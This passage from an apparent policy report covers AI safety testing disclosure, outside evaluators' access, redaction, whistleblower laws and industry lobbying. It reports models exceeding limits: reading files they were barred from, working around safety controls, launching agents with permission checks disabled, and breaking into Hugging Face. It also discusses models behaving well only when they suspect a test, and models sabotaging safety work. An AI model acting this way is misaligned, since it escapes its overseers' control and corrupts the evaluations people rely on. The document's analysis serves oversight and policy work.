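Readers would struggle to verify this judgement from the system card. The sequences are secret, so nobody outside Anthropic and Dyno can repeat the test. The charts leave out attempts that scored below the median human, so readers cannot see how badly the model did when it failed. Anthropic also does not report how the score would change if the model had a larger budget but no examples to learn from.

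The expert ratings matter more to the conclusion and are harder to check. The card does not explain why one chemist found the model useless when two others found it about as helpful as a specialist. An official would want to read the conversations, since the chemist may have used the model badly. The experts also generally tested an earlier version with its safeguards removed. Anthropic's main reason for deciding against CB-2 is the model's weaknesses, but it suspects these were somewhat worse in the earlier version than in the final model. It acknowledges that this modestly reduces its confidence.

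The card does not state what result would have led Anthropic to the opposite conclusion. It also does not include an outside assessment of the biological judgement as a whole, although it includes one by METR on the model's ability to do AI research.

In AI research, too, Anthropic now relies less on test scores. Recent models have beaten the best human results on many of its automated tests, so Anthropic did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1. It relied mostly on its staff's experience that the model was not close to replacing them, and on internal measures of how much AI speeds up their work. It removed many of those measures from the public version of its risk report. Dropping a test that every new model passes is sensible, but outsiders lose a score they could compare between models and have to take the staff's impression on trust.

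A visiting inspector could fill most of these gaps by reading the transcripts, interviewing the experts and asking for a few more runs with a larger budget. Anthropic would not have to publish any of this.

### STREAM and the grading of reports

In 2025 a group of researchers proposed a standard for what such reports should contain. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consulted 23 experts from government, universities, non-profits and AI companies, and drew up 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. They fall into six groups:

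- the threat that the test is relevant to, with an example question;
- how the testers built and graded it;
- which version of the model they tested, with which safeguards, and how they drew out its abilities;
- the scores, with a measure of uncertainty;
- a comparison, usually with human experts;
- how the developer interpreted the results, including what would have proved it wrong and how long staff had to study the results before release.

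Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for tests graded by people and those for tests graded by another model, so no more than 23 normally apply to any one test.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of them usually graded each test separately, all three then settled disagreements, and they invited the companies to object. Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one report, 8 were at best partly met, and 7 were not met by any report. Individual tests met far fewer criteria than the three reports combined. No test in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19 applicable criteria even partly, and no test in the Opus 4 report met more than 11 of 23. In OpenAI's o3 report,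 one test met 11 of 20 and another met 8 of 22.

These omissions can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, which suggested that the new model was no more capable. OpenAI had used an easier format with one correct answer per question. When the test's designers asked both models to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three. Anthropic reported a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no example question, so readers could not tell whether it tested simple facts or planning.

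None of the reports gave full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities or stated precisely what evidence would overturn their conclusions. The reasoning on Mythos 5.1 has the same weaknesses, although Anthropic does give the time, tokens, number of attempts and human comparison for the RNA task.

Most developers probably do worse than these three, since Reed and colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed at the time. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that of the seven companies it assessed, only these three reported substantial testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies in their 2025 index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

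McCaslin and colleagues accept that STREAM grades the reporting and not the test itself, so critics can object that it rewards good descriptions of bad tests. They answer that outside experts can only find a test's flaws if they know how the developer ran it. They compare STREAM to the reporting rules for clinical trials, and point out that companies often write these reports in a hurry before a launch, when a template would save time. Their argument is convincing for honest mistakes. But they also mention Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. A company willing to do that could fill in every field of a checklist, and the only protection would be for someone else to run the test.

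### What reports at release miss

Developers publish a system card when they release a model to the public. By then, their own staff have usually been using the model for weeks or months, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). For example, METR (2026) published a summary of its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but its observations dated from 23 September, so an early version of the model existed at Anthropic more than six weeks before the summary came out.

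Internal use can also be riskier than public use. A customer's chatbot normally can't access the developer's computers, but a model used inside the company may write the code that trains its successor, generate training data, run safety tests or maintain the systems meant to contain it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) calls these "privileged tasks". A model that sabotaged them or made subtle mistakes could affect every later model. A thief who stole an unreleased model would also have a system that no outsider had prepared for. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise warns that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development.

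Many safety researchers therefore want developers to report at regular intervals, whether or not they are releasing anything. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes disclosures that could be split between public documents and confidential reports to regulators, and notes that no standard procedure exists. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* offers a common format that would satisfy California's and New York's laws and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, all of which require some reporting on internal use.

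Anthropic's risk reports come close to this. Each of its system cards covers a new release, but a risk report covers all of its models at a given date, and the August 2026 edition includes unreleased ones. In it, Anthropic also describes how it reviews models before its staff start using them and how it monitors them afterwards. Regular reports let a company revise earlier conclusions. In this edition, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It had become less certain after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

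Periodic reports can also be out of date. The August report describes the situation on 15 July, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. A quarterly or half-yearly report would miss a model that a company trained and started using between two editions. To close this gap, a developer could send officials a short notice whenever its staff start using a substantially more capable model, and leave the full analysis for the next report. Executive Order 14110 had a similar effect, because it covered planned training as well as finished models.

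### Outside testers and their terms of access

Anthropic ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 itself. A company's own staff know the model best, have the most computing power and can test every version, but their employer also wants to release it. Outside testers have no stake in the release, and they sometimes find things the company missed. One of Anthropic's outside partners saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated this low severity and included it in the system card.

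METR, which grew out of the Alignment Research Center team that tested GPT-4, assesses how far models can automate AI research. It describes the terms of its work in its summaries. For 10 business days, METR (2026) could send requests to Mythos 5.1 through an API and see the model's reasoning. Anthropic also provided scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made one employee available for an interview. METR based its assessment mainly on this information and on general trends, supplemented by its own tests. Anthropic didn't pay METR, but it could review and edit METR's draft before METR approved the final text.

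| | Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5.1 | METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 | AISI's tests of leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | All versions, with and without safeguards | API access with visible reasoning; information from Anthropic | Agreed with each developer |
| Time | During training and up to release | 10 business days | Before and after release |
| Can require access | Yes | No | No |
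| What the public sees | System card and redacted risk report | Summary that Anthropic could edit | Research, trends and some individual results |

Ten days is enough to notice a large jump in ability, but not to show that a model lacks an ability, which may take weeks of attempts. METR's independence is also limited when most of its evidence comes from the company. Its summary for Mythos 5.2 has the same weakness. METR found the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers and thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. But it referred readers to a later assessment, completed in October, for which it had much more internal information. Evaluators can therefore get deeper access when a company agrees to it.

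*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside testers often get limited access, little information and not enough time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. The paper proposes three access levels so that a report can state what the testers had, since "outside experts tested the model" could describe any of them. At AL1, testers can send requests to the model and read its answers, but know little about it. At AL2, they have partial access to its workings and substantial information. At AL3, they have full access to its internals and comprehensive information. METR had more than AL1 for Mythos 5.1, since it could see the model's reasoning, but far less than AL3.

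Government institutes have other advantages. AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems since 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It can draw on Britain's cybersecurity agency and defence scientists, who may know things about weapons that a company's staff should not. The UK government says AISI also works with developers to strengthen their safeguards. However, AISI is not a regulator and does not seek to impose requirements on developers. It relies on their cooperation for access to unreleased models. It publishes much of its research as general trends, from which a reader cannot tell whether a particular company's claim is correct.

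Testing can itself be dangerous. AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests in 2026 after AI agents in one of them acted against real people. It resumed most of its work around the end of September, after introducing live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these changes. An outside tester therefore needs good security as well as access, which limits how many organisations can do the job.

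*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended protecting outside testers from legal action so that they would not depend entirely on a developer's goodwill. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement California's frontier AI law, argues that companies should disclose their evidence and governments should be able to verify it. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for independent evaluation.

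### Hazardous detail and redaction

A detailed account of a dangerous-capability test could help an attacker, but some of the details outsiders need would not, such as the number of attempts, the token budget and the experts' qualifications. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer leave sensitive details out of the public report and give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, which would confirm in the report that it had seen them. Under the STREAM standard, a developer that does this gets the same credit as one that publishes the details. Reed and colleagues add that readers would learn a lot from a single example question, partly blacked out if necessary, and that publishing it wouldn't spoil a private test.

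Redaction lets a company hide embarrassing facts along with hazardous ones. A reader of Anthropic's risk report cannot tell whether a missing figure on AI-assisted research would help a thief, help a competitor or undermine the report's conclusion. The confirming body should see the full report and state whether the omissions were justified and whether the omitted material would change a reader's view of the risk. If the company chooses and pays this body, it could still pick a lenient one. A government institute would be more credible, as long as the law lets it keep the material confidential.

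### When models suspect a test

A behavioural test is useful only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Recent models often identify a situation as a possible test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns more generally that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception by AI models, explains that a model capable of deception could behave well when it recognises a test and differently afterwards. More capable models will probably also be better at hiding this, so the problem may become harder to notice as it gets worse. A good result might mean that the model is safe, or only that it recognised the test.

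The suspicion weakens some results more than others. If a model solves a difficult biological problem, it has the ability to do so, whatever it believed about the situation. A failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because it may have held back. Results on honesty, obedience and restraint are weakened most, because they measure what a model chooses to do. An overseer can therefore rely more on a report that a model is dangerous than on a report that it is well behaved.

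Developers acknowledge the problem. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its discussion of limitations to explain that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It advised reading those results together with its findings on models' awareness that they are being tested. Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

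One reply is to rely less on staged tests and more on records of real use. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 before release and found the model working around safety controls, or starting other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish its users' tasks, not pursuing a goal of its own. Such records include only what the monitors noticed, though. Another reply is to give outside testers access to the model's internals, where they may find signs that its behaviour does not show. Both kinds of evidence are inside the company, where an official would need the right to inspect them.

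## Whistleblower channels

A company's staff already know much of the evidence an outside inspector would ask for. Engineers read the test transcripts, see which warnings their managers act on and know when a deadline cut an evaluation short. A whistleblower channel is a protected way for them to report danger or wrongdoing, inside the company or to the authorities.

Employees can report information that a company leaves out of its own privacy notices, training-data summaries and system cards. For example, an employee may know about a test that the developer skipped, or a result that a manager removed from the draft of a system card.

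Whistleblower reports can be incomplete, wrong or biased, because most employees see only part of a company's work, and some misunderstand it or have a grudge. Officials also can't rely on getting a report, since someone must both know about the problem and be willing to risk their career by reporting it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported on the documents that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes passages that forbade former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned as pay. AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) reports that this equity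 was worth millions of dollars for some people.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Quartz reported that OpenAI also released them from the promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual.

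The provision could keep people quiet even if Altman was right that OpenAI never enforced it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Few people would accept such a loss to keep the right to criticise a former employer.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked there. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems, have only weak duties to tell governments and cannot all be trusted to do so voluntarily. They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

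- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay;
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

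The last principle is the most contentious, because an employee would have to judge whether the other routes had failed, and a mistake could reveal something useful to an attacker. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and that, once a company had an adequate anonymous process, staff should use it first.

### Why ordinary whistleblower law fits badly

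The signatories called existing whistleblower protections "insufficient" because those protections focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks the signatories worried about were not yet regulated. California's general law, for example, protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken a law. In 2024 no American law required developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, so skipping the test was legal. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives the similar example of a company releasing a model without following its own safety policy.

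The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations preferred the ordinary rule, which ties protection to illegality. In a letter reprinted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they argued that this rule makes it clear who is protected and when. They wrote that a "specific and substantial danger" is a matter of opinion, especially in research, where people often disagree about what is risky.

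Clear rules also help employees, who need to know whether the law will protect them before they risk their jobs. But the ordinary rule protects reports of lawbreaking, so it doesn't cover dangerous conduct that is still legal. Legislators can fill this gap by making more of that conduct illegal or by protecting reports of danger whether or not a law was broken, and SB 53 does some of both.

### What California's SB 53 protects

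SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law therefore protects any employee who reports a breach of these rules to a government agency. LawAI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, considers this a major success because employees can, for the first time, safely tell the authorities that their company's public statements about its safety framework are false.

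SB 53 protects only "covered employees" when they report a danger that breaks no law. The law defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This might mean a few members of the safety team, or it might mean everyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident. LawAI expects that a court may have to decide.

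A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety "resulting from a catastrophic risk". According to the statute's text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), the employee may tell:

- the state's attorney general, including through a telephone hotline;
- a federal authority, a term the law does not define and which may not include members of Congress;
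- a manager with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

The largest developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting such dangers or any violation of SB 53. They must update the person who made the report each month on what they have found and done. Every quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors, but they withhold a report from anyone accused in it.

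An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the report contributed to it. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for other reasons. The court can order a temporary halt to the retaliation and make the developer pay the employee's legal fees. The state can also impose a fine of up to $10,000, which would hardly deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Damages would matter more, and LawAI says a successful whistleblower would receive them, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the available remedies are unclear and will lead to expensive litigation.

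LawAI also points out that nothing explicitly stops a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter, which would be easier if only a small group could use the channel. It adds that the external routes guarantee neither anonymity nor confidentiality. This slightly understates the hotline's protection, because an older law requires the attorney general to keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review.

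SB 53 meets only some of the demands in the right-to-warn letter. It bans contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to the authorities, but does not mention equity or public criticism. Its anonymous channel leads to the company's directors rather than an independent organisation. It also does not explicitly protect anyone who goes public, even when the danger is imminent.

An official who receives a report may have little power to act on it. The attorney general can seek penalties if a developer has broken SB 53. If the conduct is dangerous but legal, LawAI finds no clear mandate for the attorney general to intervene, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

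### The late amendments and the charge of illusion

The version of the bill that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection examined in July 2025 was broader. It protected employees and contractors whatever their role, as well as outside firms that assess catastrophic risk for a developer and those firms' staff. Amendments in early September removed contractors and outside firms, and limited the new protections to covered employees. They also narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk from harm caused by a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" to harm caused by a single incident. They broadened the bill in one respect, by lowering the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

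In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, Winshell (2025) argued that the final law looks generous but leaves out most of the people who might use it. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy had backed earlier drafts but were disappointed with the final version. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage to qualify.

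Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the result as a balance. He said that if the bill protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly against companies, which also had legitimate worries about trade secrets. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called it "a very bold new step" because it protects reports about practices that may be legal. Winshell replied that federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways have protected such reports for years and also cover contractors. Wiener said he could not recall the reasons for the late amendments, and his office would not say who took part in them.

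The critics are right about contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry, but they go too far in calling employees' protection before harm occurs an illusion. Covered employees can report a present danger if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists, even without proof. Any employee can also report a violation of a safety framework before anyone is hurt. Winshell writes that SB 53 generally protects employees only after harm has occurred, apart from predictions of a catastrophe. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but that definition determines which employees are covered and which incidents a developer must report. It does not limit what covered employees may disclose. Rosenberg's objection is stronger for dangers that break no law, because an engineer can rarely estimate whether a flaw might injure 40 people or 60.

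### Illinois, New York, the EU and Congress

Illinois largely copied California's whistleblower rules. Its frontier AI law, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same definition of a covered employee, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It requires a similar anonymous reporting channel and lets covered employees call the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. The law does not require developers to follow a published safety framework until 2028, so breaching a framework before then will not violate the law. The state's general whistleblower law, which legislators broadened in 2024, also protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

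The New York legislature's original version of its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, protected employees and contractors who report concerns, but the final law relies on the state's general whistleblower law. This may be better for staff, because the general law covers individual contractors and protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". LawAI notes that significant harm to a single person can be enough. The general law's main limitation is geographic, since most leading American developers are headquartered in California.

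The European Commission's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People who work with a provider of general-purpose AI models can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act, anonymously and in any official EU language. The AI Office can send them follow-up questions through the tool without learning who they are. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which protects people from retaliation, was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. It covers contractors and former staff, and sometimes protects people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act. The directive applies only to breaches of law, but a skipped safety test could well be one, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An engineer in San Francisco could use the reporting tool but would probably struggle to enforce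 the directive against an American employer.

A federal law would remove these differences between states. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a security weakness, a breach of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. The bill doesn't require that a danger threaten a minimum number of deaths. Twenty-two groups wrote in support of the bill to the chair of the committee responsible for it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But in June 2026, LegisLetter's page on the bill still listed no action since its referral to that committee on the day it was introduced.

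### Two people who see a skipped test

Suppose a large developer promises in its safety framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before staff use it widely. Managers skip the test to meet a deadline. An engineer on the safety team notices, and so does a self-employed biologist whom the company has hired for six months to try to misuse its models. The table shows how each law would treat the engineer and the biologist if they worked where that law applies.

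| Law | Status in December 2026 | Engineer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Protected, because the company broke its framework | Not protected, unless a court treats her as an employee |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Protected if she reasonably believes there is a catastrophic danger; from 2028, also because the company broke its framework | Not protected |
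| New York's general law | In force | Protected if she reasonably believes there is a substantial and specific danger | Same as the engineer |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Due to cover the AI Act since August 2026 | Protected if she reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act | Same as the engineer |
| Federal bill | In committee when last checked in June | Would be protected if she reported a substantial and specific danger | Same as the engineer |

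In California, if a developer's staff engineer and a contractor know the same facts, only the engineer can safely take them to the attorney general. If the contractor does so, the company can end her contract and perhaps sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement. An employee of an outside testing organisation would be in a similar position. Developers depend on such people for some of their most important safety tests, so the law leaves unprotected witnesses whom an overseer would particularly want to hear from.

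The engineer's protection also depends on what the company promised. If the framework had not mentioned the test, skipping it would probably have been legal, and she would be protected only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the model posed a catastrophic danger. A missing test is weak evidence of danger, because nobody knows what the result would have been. A vague framework therefore leaves staff with fewer breaches that they can safely report.

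### What insiders have disclosed since 2024

The best-known formal report was about contracts rather than models. In July 2024, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing reports to the agency, so the whistleblowers could allege a breach of existing law. They also gave Grassley's office a copy of their letter to the SEC. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that he was concerned the agreements might be stopping employees from talking to regulators, and he introduced his bill nine months later.

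Former employees have also spoken to Congress. William Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024 and testified at a Senate hearing that September. He said that for long periods, hundreds of the company's engineers could have exploited security weaknesses to steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. These weaknesses were directly relevant to catastrophic risk, and no system card had disclosed them.

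Other facts came out through the press, generally without legal protection for the source. The leak of OpenAI's exit agreements had the clearest effect, since the company changed them within days. OpenAI later published its whistleblowing policy, and in July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have done so in full. In July 2024 The New York Times reported, citing two unnamed sources, that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. The company had told its staff and board but not the public or the FBI.

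Kokotajlo told the same newspaper that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without approval from the safety board it had set up with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied using the model, then confirmed it and said the board had approved the tests only afterwards. Nothing suggests that the tests harmed anyone, but the companies had not followed their own procedure.

Resignations usually reveal less than whistleblower reports. When Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's long-term safety team, left in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". An official can use a statement like this to decide where to look, but it doesn't describe what happened.

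Open letters mostly make demands. In April 2025 more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the company from leaving its non-profit's control, according to Goldman (2025). OpenAI said the following month that the non-profit would stay in control. It had been negotiating with both attorneys general and faced many other critics, so the letter's influence is hard to judge.

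The most recent large disclosure was also a leak. On 24 November 2026, Mills reported the fears of more than two dozen sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*. Some said executives underestimated the risks, according to Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026). One researcher predicted that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully". Anthropic replied that keeping a model from the public while continuing to develop it "doesn't make it safe".

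SB 53 had been in force for almost 11 months by then, but these sources spoke to a reporter, which the law does not protect. They may have distrusted the official channels, or used them as well. Some may have had concerns too general to report, because a prediction about future models is not obviously a "specific and substantial danger".

### What confidentiality hides

These cases are a poor guide to which routes work best, because they are the ones that became public. SB 53 exempts whistleblower reports to the attorney general from the state's public records law and does not require companies to publish anything about their internal channels. If an anonymous report led a developer to run a test it had skipped, outsiders would see only an ordinary system card.

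From January 2027, California's attorney general must send the legislature and governor an annual report on the disclosures from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The report will contain only anonymised, combined information. A low number of disclosures could mean that companies are behaving well, that they fix problems internally or that staff are afraid to report them. The number would be more useful if the attorney general separated alleged breaches of SB 53 from reports of danger and stated how many led to an investigation. But SB 53 applies to so few companies that even this detail might help one of them work out who had reported it.

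## Industry: which disclosures companies resist and which they accept

AI companies hold most of the information that privacy advocates, creators and safety researchers ask for, and they have their own idea of what transparency should mean. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, set it out in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ITI (2022) asked legislators to decide first what a disclosure is for and who will read it. It also recommended that:

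- rules cover only high-risk uses, where a bad result could seriously affect people's health, safety, freedom or rights;
- companies choose the details, because the same facts don't suit every reader;
- companies not have to reveal source code or sensitive intellectual property;
- requirements apply only once a system is in use;
- the deployer, meaning the business that puts a system to a particular use, inform users, and not the developer of the underlying model.

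ITI accepted some disclosures that one might expect companies to resist. It supported a right to clear information about decisions that harmed people's fundamental rights, and a right to challenge those decisions. It also suggested information that a regulator might receive, including a system's scores on standard tests, how often it makes each kind of error, and how its performance compares with that of people doing the same task.

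The last two recommendations on the list would rule out most of what safety researchers want. It makes sense for a bank to explain a loan decision, because the bank knows how it used the software. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous before any customer has it, and only the developer can test an unreleased model without its safeguards. ITI called pre-deployment requirements "difficult, if not impossible, to efficiently implement". California's SB 53 nevertheless requires developers to publish disclosures by the day of release.

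### Four groups of companies

ITI wrote for the whole industry, but companies' interests have since diverged. Frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic already publish system cards and safety frameworks, so a law that requires these documents adds little to their work. They also run their best models on their own computers, where they can monitor customers and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

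Large platforms such as Google and Meta train frontier models and also put AI into search, advertising and social media, so broad AI rules affect much more of their business. They don't always agree. In June 2026, Google welcomed a federal order on reviewing new models (Fortune, 2026). Two weeks earlier, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had helped persuade President Trump not to sign such an order, according to Kahn (2026).

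Start-ups and their investors worry about fixed costs, since a compliance team that Google could easily afford could use up a small company's budget. Among them, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has been the most active opponent of state AI laws. The firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money, funded a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act.

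Makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trouble with duties that continue after release. They can't monitor how people use a downloaded model or recall it, so a law requiring either would in effect ban open-weight releases. They have less reason to oppose accident reporting. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

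### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 divided the industry in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm, and let the attorney general sue them if their model caused such harm.

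OpenAI and other large technology companies argued that the bill would chill the AI economy, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Investors and makers of open-weight models feared that developers would be held responsible for what other people did with their models. Elon Musk, who owns a competing developer, supported the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, in particular that the state punish companies after a catastrophe instead of enforcing safety standards before one. After legislators made several of these changes, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally endorse it.

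Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and appointed a working group to suggest something better. One of its three leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the bill. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which took no position on any bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Three weeks later Senator Scott Wiener added disclosure duties to SB 53, until then a smaller bill on whistleblowers and public computing. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* explains that the duties turned companies' voluntary promises into law, and that companies could redact documents to protect intellectual property.

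SB 53 left out SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and its liability for the harm they cause. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 after industry lobbying.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, but OpenAI did not. A month earlier, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), had asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with state law if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He argued that a state could not run tests that require classified knowledge. That is a fair point about testing, but he did not mention publication. A developer could undergo thorough tests under a federal agreement without publishing anything for Californians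 to read.

### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it. The company then backed the New York and Illinois laws, which have stronger requirements. With Congress deadlocked, Lehane wanted large states to pass matching laws that would "de facto create a national standard", an approach he calls reverse federalism (Politico, *The next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*).

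In Illinois, OpenAI was willing to accept more than the minimum. The state's law, SB 315, adds yearly audits by an independent outside body. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without any national standard, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill anyway, and only five legislators voted against it.

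In June 2026 OpenAI published its plan for a federal law. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) accepts public safety frameworks, yearly audits, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory federal tests of the most capable models before release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. But the plan also sets limits:

- companies could redact trade secrets and "proprietary information", a broader term;
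- they would report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models";
- the federal testing centre, CAISI, could recommend safeguards but could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline;
- the federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

In July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, and no disclosure rule covered the incident. On 21 August the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information. This would not cover a model that deceives its own developer or sabotages a safety test. Even so, Nathan Calvin, who had followed OpenAI's lobbying on SB 53, welcomed the request because many policymakers still find it strange that a model can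 be dangerous before release.

### Washington's voluntary accord and Amodei's proposals

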